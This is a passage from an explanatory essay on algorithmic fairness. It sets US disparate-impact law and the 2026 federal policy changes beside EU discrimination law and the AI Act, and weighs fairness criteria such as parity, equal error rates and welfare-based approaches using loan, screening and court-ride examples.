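By custom, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions bind the executive branch but not courts, which may find this one persuasive or ignore it. Title VII is unchanged, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) emphasizes. An employer that dropped its testing because of the opinion could therefore lose a lawsuit brought by a rejected applicant.

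The opinion also does not address age discrimination, including the age claim against Workday, because courts do not review classifications by age as strictly under the Constitution as classifications by race. Plaintiffs can still use statistics as evidence that an employer discriminated intentionally.

But an intent requirement works poorly for algorithms. Burrows warns that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer that doesn't know its model penalizes a group has no discriminatory intent to uncover, even if the disparity is large and needless.

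### What federal agencies have changed

In Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority. He objected that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when outcomes differ, and the Justice Department repeated those words when it published the opinion. Title VII creates no such presumption, since an employer can justify a disparity by proving business necessity. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but several agencies have since changed their rules or policies.

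| Date | Agency | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| December 10, 2025 | Justice Department | Removes disparate impact from its Title VI rules, which apply to organizations it funds |
| July 6, 2026 | EEOC | Rescinds its 1979 guidelines encouraging voluntary affirmative action |
| July 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Removes disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
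| July 31, 2026 | Office of Personnel Management | Removes the Uniform Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring |
| August 7, 2026 | Federal Trade Commission | Stops bringing discrimination cases based on disparate impact |
| October 26, 2026 | Labor Department | Ends rules requiring federal contractors to prepare affirmative action plans based on race and sex |

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Congress never added disparate impact to it, so that form of liability existed only in agencies' regulations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under those regulations. Once an agency repeals its rule, nobody can enforce disparate-impact liability under it, whereas a rejected job applicant can still sue under Title VII. The departments of Education, Health and Transportation have also moved towards repealing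 their own Title VI disparate-impact rules.

In credit, borrowers can still sue, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not spell out a disparate impact test as Title VII does, so they have to persuade a court that the statute covers such claims without the regulation's support. The effect on lenders' own testing may be larger. The lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues worried more about examiners than about lawsuits, and many will probably test less if examiners stop asking about disparities.

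The Federal Trade Commission's reasons for abandoning disparate impact resemble the constitutional argument. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the agency argues that pursuing unintentional discrimination exceeds its authority and in effect makes companies base decisions on race. Any new case like the one against Rite Aid would need a different legal basis.

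The Labor Department had less choice because, as it explains in the Federal Register (2026), its contractor rules implemented an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. Repealing those rules also removed the department's copy of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, according to HR Daily Advisor. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited the June opinion when it dropped the Guidelines, but it still requires hiring tests to be job-related and based on sound job analysis. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, this change has limited practical impact on private employers.

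The EEOC's own copy matters more to them. The agency planned to withdraw it in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the latest step Law360 reports is the White House review. In October 2026 the EEOC also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

Withdrawal would not change liability, because the EEOC acknowledges that it can make binding rules under Title VII only about procedure, records and reports. Employers would, however, lose an accepted method for proving that a test predicts job performance. The method is burdensome. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates test results with performance at work. But courts may keep using the method's principles, so an employer that discards its old studies could lose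 its best defence.

The EEOC has also proposed ending two data requirements. One is the duty to keep records that allow an analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. The other is the annual report on workforce demographics that tens of thousands of private employers have to submit, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The agency estimates that these reports cost employers about $273 million a year. They count employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates or error rates. Audits depend on group data about applicants, so ending the recordkeeping duty could harm them more than ending the reports would.

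### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. The law required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintended disparate impact. It also imposed disclosure and reporting duties.

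The AI company xAI sued over Colorado's law on April 9, 2026, and the federal government asked to join the case two weeks later. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated equal protection both by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex and by exempting algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". In May 2026, before the duty of care had taken effect, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on disclosure, which left little for a court to decide about the old duty.

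The second claim was stronger. An exemption for algorithms that favour some groups to increase diversity encourages companies to use race, and a state would struggle to justify such an exemption since the Harvard ruling. But Colorado could have deleted the exemption and kept the duty of reasonable care. The first claim depends on whether that duty pushes companies to balance outcomes by race, and the law set no ratio they had to meet.

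A Justice Department official complained that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". This confuses a model's scores with the decisions based on them, and a different model with less disparity may be just as accurate.

### How strong is the pressure?

The Office of Legal Counsel claims that disparate impact law "structurally compels" racial discrimination unless courts confine it narrowly. *Ricci* is a clear example of this pressure on employers, but one city's decision doesn't show how employers usually respond. The Office's more general evidence is that almost every hiring practice has some adverse impact on some group, so an employer can never be sure it is safe from liability.

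The ban on separate cutoffs and the ruling in *Teal* discourage quotas by making them a poor defence. The interviews with lenders, many of which keep data on race away from their modellers, suggest that firms respond more cautiously than the argument assumes. But a small employer without statisticians might well find it easier to hire to a quota.

The pressure is real, but "compels" is too strong a word for it. The amount of pressure also depends on the rule. A regulator that treated every ratio below 0.8 as illegal would create far more pressure than a court that asks whether an equally good test was available.

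### Comparing models and sorting people

Defenders of disparate-impact liability can also argue that choosing between models isn't the same as sorting people by race. Suppose an employer has two models that make the same number of errors. Neither uses race, and both select 1,300 of 2,000 applicants. The first selects 800 people from group A and 500 from B, and the second selects 750 and 550. The employer chooses the second because the gap is smaller. It rejects some people in A whom the first would have selected, but it would also reject anyone in B with the same record.

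The Office of Legal Counsel argues that this is still discrimination, because even a race-neutral action intended to alter the racial balance harms the group whose share falls. *Ricci* offers some support, since the Court found discrimination even though New Haven discarded every candidate's results. But the city already knew who would lose a promotion. The Court added that an employer may consider, before it gives a test, how to design the test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares models before any of them has scored an applicant is in a similar position, while one that retrains its model because it dislikes last month's selections is closer to New Haven.

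Under the opinion's third limit, an employer can still be liable for refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparity, so the law gives it a reason to adopt that alternative because of the disparity. If doing so is racial discrimination, even the narrowed doctrine gives employers a reason to discriminate. Otherwise, comparing models by their effects on racial groups must sometimes be lawful. The second conclusion is more plausible, and it weakens the opinion's case for narrowing the doctrine so far.

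### Accuracy for each group

The equal protection argument usually made against parity applies at least as strongly to rules that use race to be more accurate. If the college in the example were public and the groups were racial, the most accurate rule would openly make each applicant's result depend on race. The college would need one of the few justifications the Supreme Court still accepts, which have not included better prediction. The rule's equal accuracy for both groups wouldn't help the college, because equal protection is an individual right.

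The argument therefore applies more strongly against using race to improve accuracy than against a race-blind search for a model with less disparity, even though the more accurate rule does not aim for racial balance. The bowel cancer predictions showed that a rule that ignores race can be less accurate than one that uses it. A public hospital would have a better justification for using race than a college, since it would be trying to prevent deaths and need not deny screening to one patient to offer it to another. The Supreme Court has not decided whether that justification is enough. It applies a less demanding test to sex classifications, so accuracy may more easily justify using sex.

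A decision-maker can often improve accuracy for a group without using anyone's race as an input. It can measure errors by group, look for information that improves predictions where errors are high, and apply one rule to everybody. Suppose a lender adds rent payment records because its scores miss reliable borrowers in B. The change may also raise B's approval rate, but it seems lawful even on the Office of Legal Counsel's view because its purpose is accuracy. A lender that added the same records in order to approve more people in B would be at greater risk, even if its model and decisions were identical. On that view, whether a model is lawful could depend on evidence of the company's purpose, such as internal emails.

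## How European law treats each criterion

Four European Union directives ban unintended as well as intended discrimination, and the American constitutional doubts about disparate impact have little counterpart there. As in the United States, a claimant can begin a case by showing unequal selection rates. But under European law the organisation, not the claimant, must then show that no fairer rule would have served its purpose.

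### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral rule that puts people with the trait at a particular disadvantage. The directives on race and sex apply to services such as loans, while the one on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only to employment. National laws often go further than the directives.

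Direct discrimination is unlawful unless legislation expressly allows it, for example where a job genuinely requires the trait. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination under the proportionality test, which requires a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary to achieve it.

In the loan example, a claimant would point to approval rates of 80% and 50%. The lender would reply that it wants to avoid defaults and that its scores predict them. It would also have to show that it couldn't avoid defaults equally well while refusing fewer people in B. A rule that predicted badly for B would be hard to defend as appropriate. This is as close as the test comes to per-group optimality. The college's pooled rule would probably be allowed, as it would in the United States, because its selection rates are equal.

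### Test-Achats and accurate statistics

A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same premiums, but it let member states exempt insurers with accurate statistics showing that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exemption, and the Court of Justice struck it down in 2011. Insurers have had to ignore sex when pricing new contracts since 21 December 2012.

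Separate premiums can be more accurate for both sexes, like the separate pension charges in *Manhart*, but accuracy was no defence in either case.

The Court ruled on narrow grounds. The directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no end date contradicted the directive's aim. The Court didn't hold that group statistics are always irrelevant. Insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex if these affect risk in their own right. The European Commission's guidance after the ruling gave the example of engine size in car insurance.

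### Why there is no fixed threshold

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found that European courts usually describe an unlawful disparity with phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more". Numbers are rare, and they don't all measure the same thing:

| Case | Statistic | Enough to suggest discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nolte* (adviser's opinion) | Women were 60% of those affected | Probably not |
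| *Moreno* | Women were 80% of those affected | Yes |
| *Gerster* | Women were 87% of those affected | Yes |
| *Seymour-Smith* | 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement | Apparently not |

*Seymour-Smith* concerned a British rule that workers needed two years in a job before they could claim unfair dismissal. Women met this requirement at 0.89 times the rate of men, which would pass the American four-fifths rule. The Court of Justice doubted that this disparity was large enough on its own, but said that a smaller one could count if it persisted for a long time. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords found the disparity large enough but accepted the government's justification.

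In the loan example, B receives 500 of the 700 refusals, or 71%, which falls between the figures in *Nolte* and *Moreno*. This share depends heavily on the size of the group. If B had only 100 applicants, refused at the same rate, it would receive 50 of 250 refusals, or 20%. Wachter and colleagues use the term "negative dominance" for the version of the test in which the protected group must make up most of the people disadvantaged and a minority of those advantaged. They object that this version gives minorities less protection because they are minorities.

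Judges have reasons to avoid a fixed threshold. The same gap may matter more if the harm is serious or the group has a history of exclusion. Statistics may not exist, and disputes over them favour whoever can afford experts. In *Schnorbus*, the Court found without statistics that a preference for applicants who had done compulsory military service disadvantaged women, since Germany conscripted only men.

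Wachter and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate fairness under EU law, because someone has to choose the relevant population, the groups to compare and the acceptable disparity. They think only courts, legislators and regulators have the legitimacy to make these choices. This argument is convincing against software that certifies a model as lawful. It is weaker against a published rule of thumb that courts could depart from, which developers could at least use to decide when to investigate. Wachter and colleagues themselves worry that, without common standards, developers will pick whichever measure makes their system look best.

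### Conditional demographic disparity

They propose a standard statistic and leave the verdict to the judge. The statistic builds on *Seymour-Smith*, where the Court said the "best approach" was to compare the proportions of men and women who could and could not meet the requirement. Demographic disparity exists when a group's share of the refusals exceeds its share of the acceptances. In the loan example, B accounts for 71% of the refusals and 38% of the acceptances.

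Conditional demographic disparity makes the same comparison among people who share a legitimate trait, such as the department to which they applied, and then averages the results. If $n_r$ of $n$ applicants have trait $r$, and the group's shares of refusals and acceptances among them are $R_r$ and $S_r$, the measure as a single number is

$$\text{CDD} = \sum_r \frac{n_r}{n}\,(R_r - S_r).$$

Wachter and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the six departments for which they give figures, women did worse overall:

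| | Women's share of rejections | Women's share of admissions |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants together | 46% | 32% |
| Averaged across departments | 40% | 42% |

The disparity falls from 14 points to minus 2, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Negative dominance would have missed even the overall disparity, since women received fewer than half of the rejections.

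As with conditional parity, the answer depends on the chosen trait. Conditioning on department removes the apparent bias from the departments' admissions decisions, but leaves open why the university offered so few places in the subjects women chose. The average can also hide opposite disparities. One department admitted 82% of its female applicants and 62% of its male applicants, and another department with the reverse rates could cancel out that difference.

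A more serious weakness is that the measure ignores outcomes. In the college example, the pooled rule selects everyone with the signal and nobody without it, so conditioning on the signal reveals no disparity, even though the rule misjudges 80% of group B. Wachter and colleagues designed the measure for decisions with no reliable record of the right answer. Where such a record exists, a court would learn more by also examining errors.

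### Criteria that trust existing labels

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter et al., 2021) calls a criterion "bias preserving" if a rule that perfectly reproduced the recorded labels would always satisfy it. Of 20 criteria in an earlier review, 11 meet this definition, including equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. Two more do if perfect prediction doesn't require the protected trait. The paper calls statistical parity and its conditional version "bias transforming" because they can require decisions that depart from the labels. Per-group optimality isn't on the list, but it is bias preserving by the same definition.

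They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means changing the conditions that hold groups back as well as treating people alike. An organisation that uses a bias-preserving criterion where inequality is already known may therefore give claimants initial evidence of discrimination and have to justify its choice. Their opening example is the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It fitted grades to each school's past results, which capped the grades of strong students at schools that had done badly.

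One reply is that the labels matter more than the criterion. Equal error rates preserve prejudice if the label is an earlier manager's hiring decision, but if the label is an accurate record of repayment, they preserve a fact about who repaid, however unjust its causes. The exam example also supports the opposite view, because a strong student at a weak school suffered when the algorithm gave too much weight to other students' results. A more accurate estimate would have helped that student.

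The boundary between the two categories is also less firm than their names suggest. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that equalized odds is conditional parity with the label as the condition. A lender could satisfy a "transforming" criterion and still preserve nearly the same bias by conditioning on a credit score that closely tracks the label. In a 2023 paper subtitled *Why the Law is not a Decision Tree*, Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues find that value judgements often go unstated in both fairness metrics and the Court's reasoning. Sorting criteria into the two categories still prompts developers to ask whether the labels are reliable.

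### When a proxy counts as the trait

Wachter and colleagues expect most automated discrimination to be indirect, because few systems use protected traits openly. But Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that some common forms of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination. The difference matters because the proportionality test is not a defence to direct discrimination, so a system's accuracy would not justify the discrimination.

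Courts already treat some proxies for a protected trait as the trait itself. The Court of Justice regards refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination. An experimental Amazon recruiting tool that marked down graduates of two women's colleges seems to be a similar case, since ordinarily only women graduate from them.

Most proxies are less closely tied to a protected characteristic. In *Jyske Finans*, the Court held that someone's country of birth doesn't by itself establish their ethnic origin. If A and B were ethnic groups, the overlap between address and group probably wouldn't be enough to make the earlier address rule direct discrimination, because a tenth of each group lives on the other side of town.

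The reason for using a proxy can matter too. In *CHEZ*, a Bulgarian electricity company placed meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company did it for reasons relating to ethnic origin, even though other residents were also affected. That reasoning covers a lender who uses addresses in order to exclude B. It is much harder to apply to a model that infers ethnicity from hundreds of weak clues without anybody intending it. The argument for direct discrimination is strongest where a single input reveals the trait.

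### Correction or positive action?

A lender that set cutoffs of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B would treat applicants differently because of their group. It might defend the cutoffs as positive action, meaning a measure to compensate for a group's disadvantages. The Court of Justice allows positive action within strict limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in public jobs. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference that still let the employer choose a man after considering each candidate individually. Fixed cutoffs for each group look much more like the preference rejected in *Kalanke*.

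Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that many corrections to algorithms are not positive action. Calling a correction a preference assumes that the uncorrected system was neutral. If the system was discriminating, the correction only stops the discrimination, and the strict limits on positive action should not apply. The paper also proposes replacing the duty to refrain from discrimination with a positive duty to prevent harm.

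Their argument is most persuasive when the error is in the data. If a credit bureau leaves out B's repayments to informal lenders, adding them gives B's applicants the scores they should have had. The argument is less persuasive when the scores are right. The lender with two cutoffs refuses someone in A with a 60% chance of repaying and approves someone in B with the same chance. Even if B suffered a past injustice, this doesn't correct an error in the lender's prediction. Methods such as reweighting training data, which change a model without giving anyone a separate cutoff, fall between these cases, and their legal status is unsettled.

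### What the AI Act asks about bias

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its "high-risk" category includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Providers, the organisations that develop such systems, must examine their data for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them. Where appropriate, they must also tell users how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act does not set a maximum disparity or prescribe a fairness criterion.

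These duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

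A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and sexual orientation, which auditors need to compare groups under either criterion. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process this data to detect and correct bias. The amendments also added Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. For example, a bank that buys a credit model can now use such data to test the model on its own applicants.

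The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate. The organisation must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. The ban on access by other parties could make outside audits difficult. The deletion rule also fits poorly with permanent cutoffs for each ethnic group, which would require the lender to keep using the data. For organisations not subject to the high-risk duties, Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to look for bias.

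### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam tried to meet such demands voluntarily. The city left sex and nationality out of the inputs to its model, Smart Check, and trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The city reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap in tests.

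In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Statistical parity would have been the easiest criterion to check. Equal error rates were closer to the city's concern about wrongful investigations, but they relied on caseworkers' judgements of which applications were "investigation-worthy", so they could preserve any bias in those judgements. Suppose caseworkers had needlessly investigated 20 of every 100 blameless migrants and recorded those cases as worthy. A model that copied them perfectly would flag the same 20 people, and an audit against the caseworkers' labels would find no wrongful flags.

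Per-group optimality requires that no other method would have judged any group more accurately, and the obvious comparison was with the city's caseworkers. The pilot gave the city little reason to think the model was better than the caseworkers for any group. That would also have weakened the city's defence against a claim of indirect discrimination. Catching fraud is a legitimate aim, but a city would struggle to show that a model is necessary when its existing staff do the job at least as well.

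## Whether fairness has a single definition

Amsterdam could have checked its fraud model for equal selection rates, equal error rates or accuracy within each group, and European law did not settle which to use. Perhaps no criterion is right everywhere, either because the criteria apply to different things or because the right one depends on the circumstances. Some people would drop all of these criteria and compare consequences instead. Others think the choice of criterion matters less than reforming the institution that uses the rule.

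The loan example and the earlier diabetes screening example are both useful for evaluating these views. Nearly all loan applicants want to be approved. In the screening example, there are enough blood tests for everyone, but patients benefit from one only if they are likely enough to be ill.

### Predictions and allocations

*On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness* (Beigang, 2022) divides a decision system into a model that estimates a probability and a function that turns the estimate into a decision. The model is unfair if it is systematically wrong about a group, but the decisions can be unfair even if every estimate is right. For example, a firm may know that people whose parents already work there are more productive. Non-Christian applicants, many of them children of recent immigrants, seldom have such parents. Using this fact in hiring gives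 equally talented and diligent people unequal chances, which violates Rawls's principle of equal opportunity.

For each kind of good, Beigang would list the traits that decisions must not correlate with and the traits they must correlate with, assuming perfect predictions. Statistical parity puts the protected trait on the first list and leaves the second empty. On this view, parity is a standard for decisions rather than predictions, so it is no objection that a perfect predictor violates it. The estimate that parity would increase violent crime in Broward County shows at most that parity is the wrong standard for detention.

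The division does separate parity from calibration. A lender can keep its calibrated scores and reach parity with a separate cutoff for each group. But per-group optimality also applies to decisions, and separate cutoffs make the lender's decisions less accurate. Restating per-group optimality as a requirement on scores alone would let the lender meet both criteria, but the people in A whom the lender now refuses would still ask why someone in B with the same score gets a loan. The original dispute is whether loans should go to the people most likely to repay or at equal rates to both groups, and Beigang deliberately leaves it open.

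The division works better for diabetes. A diagnosis is a prediction, so parity doesn't apply to it. But predictions can still be unjust in themselves, as *On the Site of Predictive Justice* argues, because someone has to decide which patients' data to collect and how carefully.

Predictive criteria also conflict with one another. Beigang illustrates predictive fairness with a form of equalized odds that compares average scores among people with the same outcome. The lender's scores fail this test, although they are perfectly calibrated. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) proposes to resolve a similar conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity by matching, or comparing only similar people from the two groups.

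If an auditor matches the loan applicants by score, each group keeps 200 people in the top band, 300 in the middle and 200 in the bottom. The lender's ordinary rule then approves 500 of 700 people in each group, with the same error rates and the same share of borrowers repaying. Every criterion holds, even statistical parity. But the auditor has dropped 300 of A's safest applicants and 300 of B's riskiest, who account for the entire difference between the groups. Matching is reasonable for someone who thinks that a difference in scores justifies a difference in approvals, but it removes the difference in scores that someone else might consider unjust.

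### Letting the context decide

If the right principle varies with the good, it may vary with other circumstances too. Several criteria have the same form, requiring equal treatment for people who are alike in some respect. Plain parity counts everybody as alike. Equalized odds compares people with the same recorded outcome, and a single threshold treats people with the same estimated risk alike. To choose among them is to choose what can justify treating people differently, and four questions bear on that choice:

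| Question | Loans | Diabetes screening |
|---|---|---|
| Is the label reliable? | Mostly, unless records omit informal loans | Yes, if a blood test confirms it |
| Is the good scarce? | Sometimes | No |
| Who bears the errors? | Lender and borrower | The patient |
| Did the decision-maker cause the gap? | Possibly, through past exclusion | Rarely |

For diabetes, all four answers favour accurate estimates and the same threshold for everyone, whereas parity would harm patients in both groups.

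For loans, the relevant facts can support different policies. Accurate records and the harm that default does to borrowers are reasons to judge applicants by their chance of repaying, but a lender's history of excluding group B is a reason to accept some losses to help that group. Listing the relevant facts doesn't settle how much each one counts, so the contextual view is most useful where people already agree on that.

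### Choosing by consequences

Economists weigh such considerations with a social welfare function, which gives one number to a whole distribution of well-being. Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, use a well-known family of these functions. If $u_i$ is person $i$'s expected well-being, the aim is to maximize

$$W_\alpha = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad W_1 = \sum_i \log u_i \ \text{ when } \alpha = 1.$$

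At $\alpha = 0$, only the total matters. At $\alpha = 1$, a 10% gain counts the same for a poor person as for a rich one. As $\alpha$ grows further, $W_\alpha$ approaches Rawls's concern for the worst off. With a fixed number of places, the best policy selects the people whose selection raises $W_\alpha$ most.

To apply this to the loan example, suppose that everyone in A starts with a well-being of 5 and everyone in B with 1. Repaying a loan adds 1 and defaulting subtracts 1. The expected gain from a loan is then 0.8 in the top band and 0.2 in the middle band, while in the bottom band a loan does an expected harm of 0.4. The best policy depends on how many loans there are:

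| Loans available | Best policy at $\alpha = 0$ | Best policy at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 500 in A, 200 in B | 200 in A, 500 in B |
| 1,000 | Top bands first, then any 300 from the middle bands | 500 in A, 500 in B |
| 1,300 | 800 in A, 500 in B | 800 in A, 500 in B |

With 1,000 loans, concern for the worse off leads to exact parity. With 700, it leads to a higher approval rate for B, because a gain of 0.2 is a 20% increase for someone in B's middle band, while a gain of 0.8 is only a 16% increase for someone in A's top band. With 1,300, everyone who would gain from a loan gets one, so $\alpha$ makes no difference.

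That last policy is the lender's original rule, so per-group optimality is also a special case. It results when the good isn't scarce and the loss reflects the interests of the people affected. Screening for diabetes meets both conditions, so the best policy is to test everyone who would benefit, whatever the value of $\alpha$. None of the policies at $\alpha = 1$ satisfies equalized odds. With 1,000 loans, for example, 65% of repayers in A get a loan, compared with 71% in B.

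Chen and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a more general model, in which the protected group starts out worse off and the gains from selection vary within each group. In a scenario based on job interviews, where 60% of candidates are selected, parity is best when $\alpha$ is 0.833. At $\alpha = 1$, which they call the most widely defended and applied version, the best policy typically selects the protected group at a higher rate than everyone else. In a scenario based on mortgages, selection would harm a third of the protected group, and no value of $\alpha$ leads to parity if 80% of all applicants are to get a loan. They also find that if the number of people selected equals the number qualified, the only way to equalize true positive rates is to select exactly the qualified people, which leaves no room for concern with fairness beyond accuracy. These results rest on invented figures,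 so they show when the criteria can follow from a concern for welfare but not how often they do.

The approach improves on a bare criterion because it accounts for how decisions affect people. But much of the old disagreement is now about $\alpha$. With 700 loans, the favoured group changes from A to B when $\alpha$ passes about 0.87, and no experiment on borrowers can establish whether 0.8 or 0.9 is the right value. The function also does not depend on group membership. It favours B because B's members are poorer, and it would favour an equally poor member of A just as much. Someone who thinks that a gap between groups is bad in itself, perhaps because it marks one of them as inferior, has to add that concern separately.

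*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) does add it, using the example of a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, that could pay for clients' rides to court. A client who misses a court date may be arrested and spend weeks in jail. To prevent as many missed dates as possible, the office would favour clients who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap. Vietnamese clients tend to live further away. Using records of 22,283 cases, and assuming that everyone who gets a ride attends, the researchers estimate that spending an $80,000 budget this way would provide $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

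One proposal is to maximize a policy's benefit minus a penalty for unequal spending, with a weight $\lambda$ on the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ only the benefit counts, and a large enough $\lambda$ produces parity. In a simulation of this approach, a policymaker with a moderate $\lambda$ prefers a policy between these extremes, so requiring either extreme would lead to a policy that is worse by the policymaker's own standards.

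In the loan example, closing the approval gap by one percentage point adds two errors. A lender willing to accept fewer than two errors per point should leave the gap alone, and one willing to accept more should close it completely. Refusing A's middle band is still the way to close it with the fewest added errors, since the penalty falls just as much when A loses loans as when B gains them. A lender that cares about borrowers would have to include their welfare too.

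### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that "formal" algorithmic fairness is too narrow because it examines a single decision point and takes as given both the inequalities that precede it and the harms that follow. A college that judges all applicants by the same grades and test scores may be perfectly accurate and still reproduce the effects of unequal schools. Green's "substantive" alternative draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who both see inequality mainly as social hierarchy. Green argues that reformers should reduce both the disparities that feed into a decision and the harm to people who get an unfavourable one.

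If better-paid work moved 300 people from B's bottom band to its top band, the two groups would have identical scores and the lender's ordinary rule would satisfy every criterion, because the criteria conflict mathematically only when the groups are unequal. If refused applicants could get a small public loan, the approval rates would still be 80% and 50%, but a refusal would do less harm. Similarly, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note, courts could jail fewer people for missing a date, and then it would matter less who gets a ride to court.

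These reforms may well do more good than any change to the lender's thresholds, but "escape" is too strong a word, because someone has to set a threshold until the groups are equal or the decision is harmless. The lender can't raise wages in B's neighbourhoods, and it has 2,000 applications to decide now. Similarly, a doctor who supports cleaner air and better access to care still needs the best estimate of whether this patient has diabetes.

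Reformers also need measurements to tell whether they are succeeding. Bian and You argue that well-defined fairness measures remain undervalued, because small undetected biases can grow as people and algorithms learn from each other's decisions. They agree with Green that mathematics alone is not enough. Green's argument is most useful before an institution builds a model, when it can still consider whether a different policy would make the prediction less important.

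### What the public judges fair

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two online experiments with 1,193 people in the United States. In one, 598 participants read about an algorithm that helps companies choose whom to interview. In the other, 595 read about one that helps courts decide on bail. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four descriptions. In the first three, the algorithm either treated similar people alike whatever their group, favoured historically marginalized groups, or favoured historically privileged groups. The fourth left this information out. Participants then rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it.

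In both experiments, participants rated equal treatment higher than favouring either group. They rated a hiring algorithm that favoured marginalized groups above one that favoured privileged groups, but rated the two kinds of bail algorithm about equally badly. The more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported a hiring algorithm that favoured marginalized groups. Views on bail differed more clearly by race than by politics, and white participants rated a bail algorithm that favoured marginalized groups as less fair than other participants did. Some participants first read two paragraphs about historical discrimination, which made no significant difference to their ratings.

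The experiments are good evidence that many Americans dislike separate thresholds for different groups. They are weaker evidence about statistical parity, because participants did not learn the selection rates. An algorithm that treats similar people alike could approve 80% of one group and 50% of the other, as the lender does.

Earlier studies that Lima and colleagues review asked about more specific criteria. For loans, people preferred decisions that considered each applicant's repayment rate. For predictions of child maltreatment, they preferred equal true positive and false positive rates, and for bail, equal false positive rates. These preferences suggest that people's judgements of fairness depend on context, although the studies also offered different options.

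Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 136 Americans about a version of the court example in which Black residents make up half the population and live farther from the courthouse. Most would accept more missed court dates to give Black clients more rides. On average, both Democrats and Republicans wanted Black clients to get about half of the rides, which is parity, but preferences varied widely within each party. The sample is small, and unlike most surveys, this one made the tradeoff between equality and missed court dates explicit.

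Surveys like this can help an agency estimate how much weight its public gives equality and anticipate that people may reject a policy as illegitimate. They can't show whether arrest records are accurate or how much a default hurts a borrower. A majority's approval also doesn't make a rule fair to the minority who bear its errors. As Lima and colleagues suggest, some of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about who is marginalized, and those beliefs can be mistaken.

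### Who should choose

Wong concludes in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that disagreement over how to define fairness makes the choice of criterion political. Each criterion serves some people's interests better than others'. Judges who use COMPAS want it to predict reoffending correctly, while defendants, especially those in a minority group, want protection from being wrongly labelled high risk. Requiring equal error rates may also expose the public to more crime, which raises the further question of how to distribute risk fairly. Imposing a serious risk on people without their consent is normally wrong, so whoever chooses the criterion owes those affected a justification.

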